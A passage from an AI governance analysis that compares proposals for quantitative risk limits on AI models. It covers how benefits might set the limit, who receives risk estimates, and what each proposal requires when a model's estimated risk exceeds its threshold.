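Koessler and colleagues would have the regulator count benefits when it sets the limit. A regulator that expected large benefits from AI might choose 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, and this model's mean estimate would then pass. The advantage is that the regulator makes the trade-off once, in general terms, before any company has a particular product to defend.

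Shipping regulators worked out how much benefit would justify the risk of one death. They took the ratio from aviation, which has good accident statistics, and used company revenue to measure the benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery, and it would include sales of a product that merely replaced an equally good one.

In SaferAI's framework, benefits can affect both the size of a developer's risk budget and how the developer divides it. The size can change because Campos and colleagues accept a detailed cost-benefit analysis as a reason to depart from other industries' risk limits.

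Caputo and colleagues consider letting a model's benefits justify its release even from a high risk tier. They would postpone this until researchers can measure benefits better, and focus on harm for now. But a regulator that ignored benefits entirely would have no basis for setting the risk limit at 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in a million.

### After the model fails

Suppose everyone agrees to use the mean, and the model fails at 1 in 200. What happens next still depends on the proposal.

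| Proposal | Form of estimate | Who sets the limit | Who receives the estimate | If the risk is above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI thresholds (Koessler and colleagues) | Likelihood and severity, usually as added risk | Ideally regulators; otherwise companies | The company; a regulator if it asks for details | More safeguards or tests, or notice to the board or regulator; no automatic ban |
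| Affirmative safety (Wasil and colleagues) | Evidence that each risk is below a probability limit | Regulator | Regulator | The developer has not made the case it needs to develop or deploy the system |
| SaferAI (Campos and colleagues) | Probability times severity per year, or the probability of a described scenario | Ideally regulators; developers until then | Senior managers, the board and "relevant stakeholders" | Stronger safeguards; development stops until they are good enough |
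| PRA for AI (Wisakanto and colleagues) | Bands for likelihood and severity, converted to a risk level from 0 to 9 | Not specified | Not specified; possible users include developers, regulators and insurers | Not specified; examples range from monitoring to a halt |
| Oxford tiers (Caputo and colleagues) | Chance of a stated harm where possible; otherwise scenarios or capabilities | Governments, after public debate | Not specified; company reporting or outside audits suggested | Safeguards to reach a lower tier; no deployment if they fall short |

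The GovAI proposal would let the company release the model anyway if it had good reason to distrust the estimate, and a range this wide would make such a reason easy to find.

In several of these proposals, the developer calculates the estimate and is also the first to judge it, so it can choose between reporting 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200 before anyone outside sees either number. A regulator that received only the median could not calculate the mean. If it also received the 95th percentile and the shape of the curve, it could calculate the mean without relying on the developer's choice.
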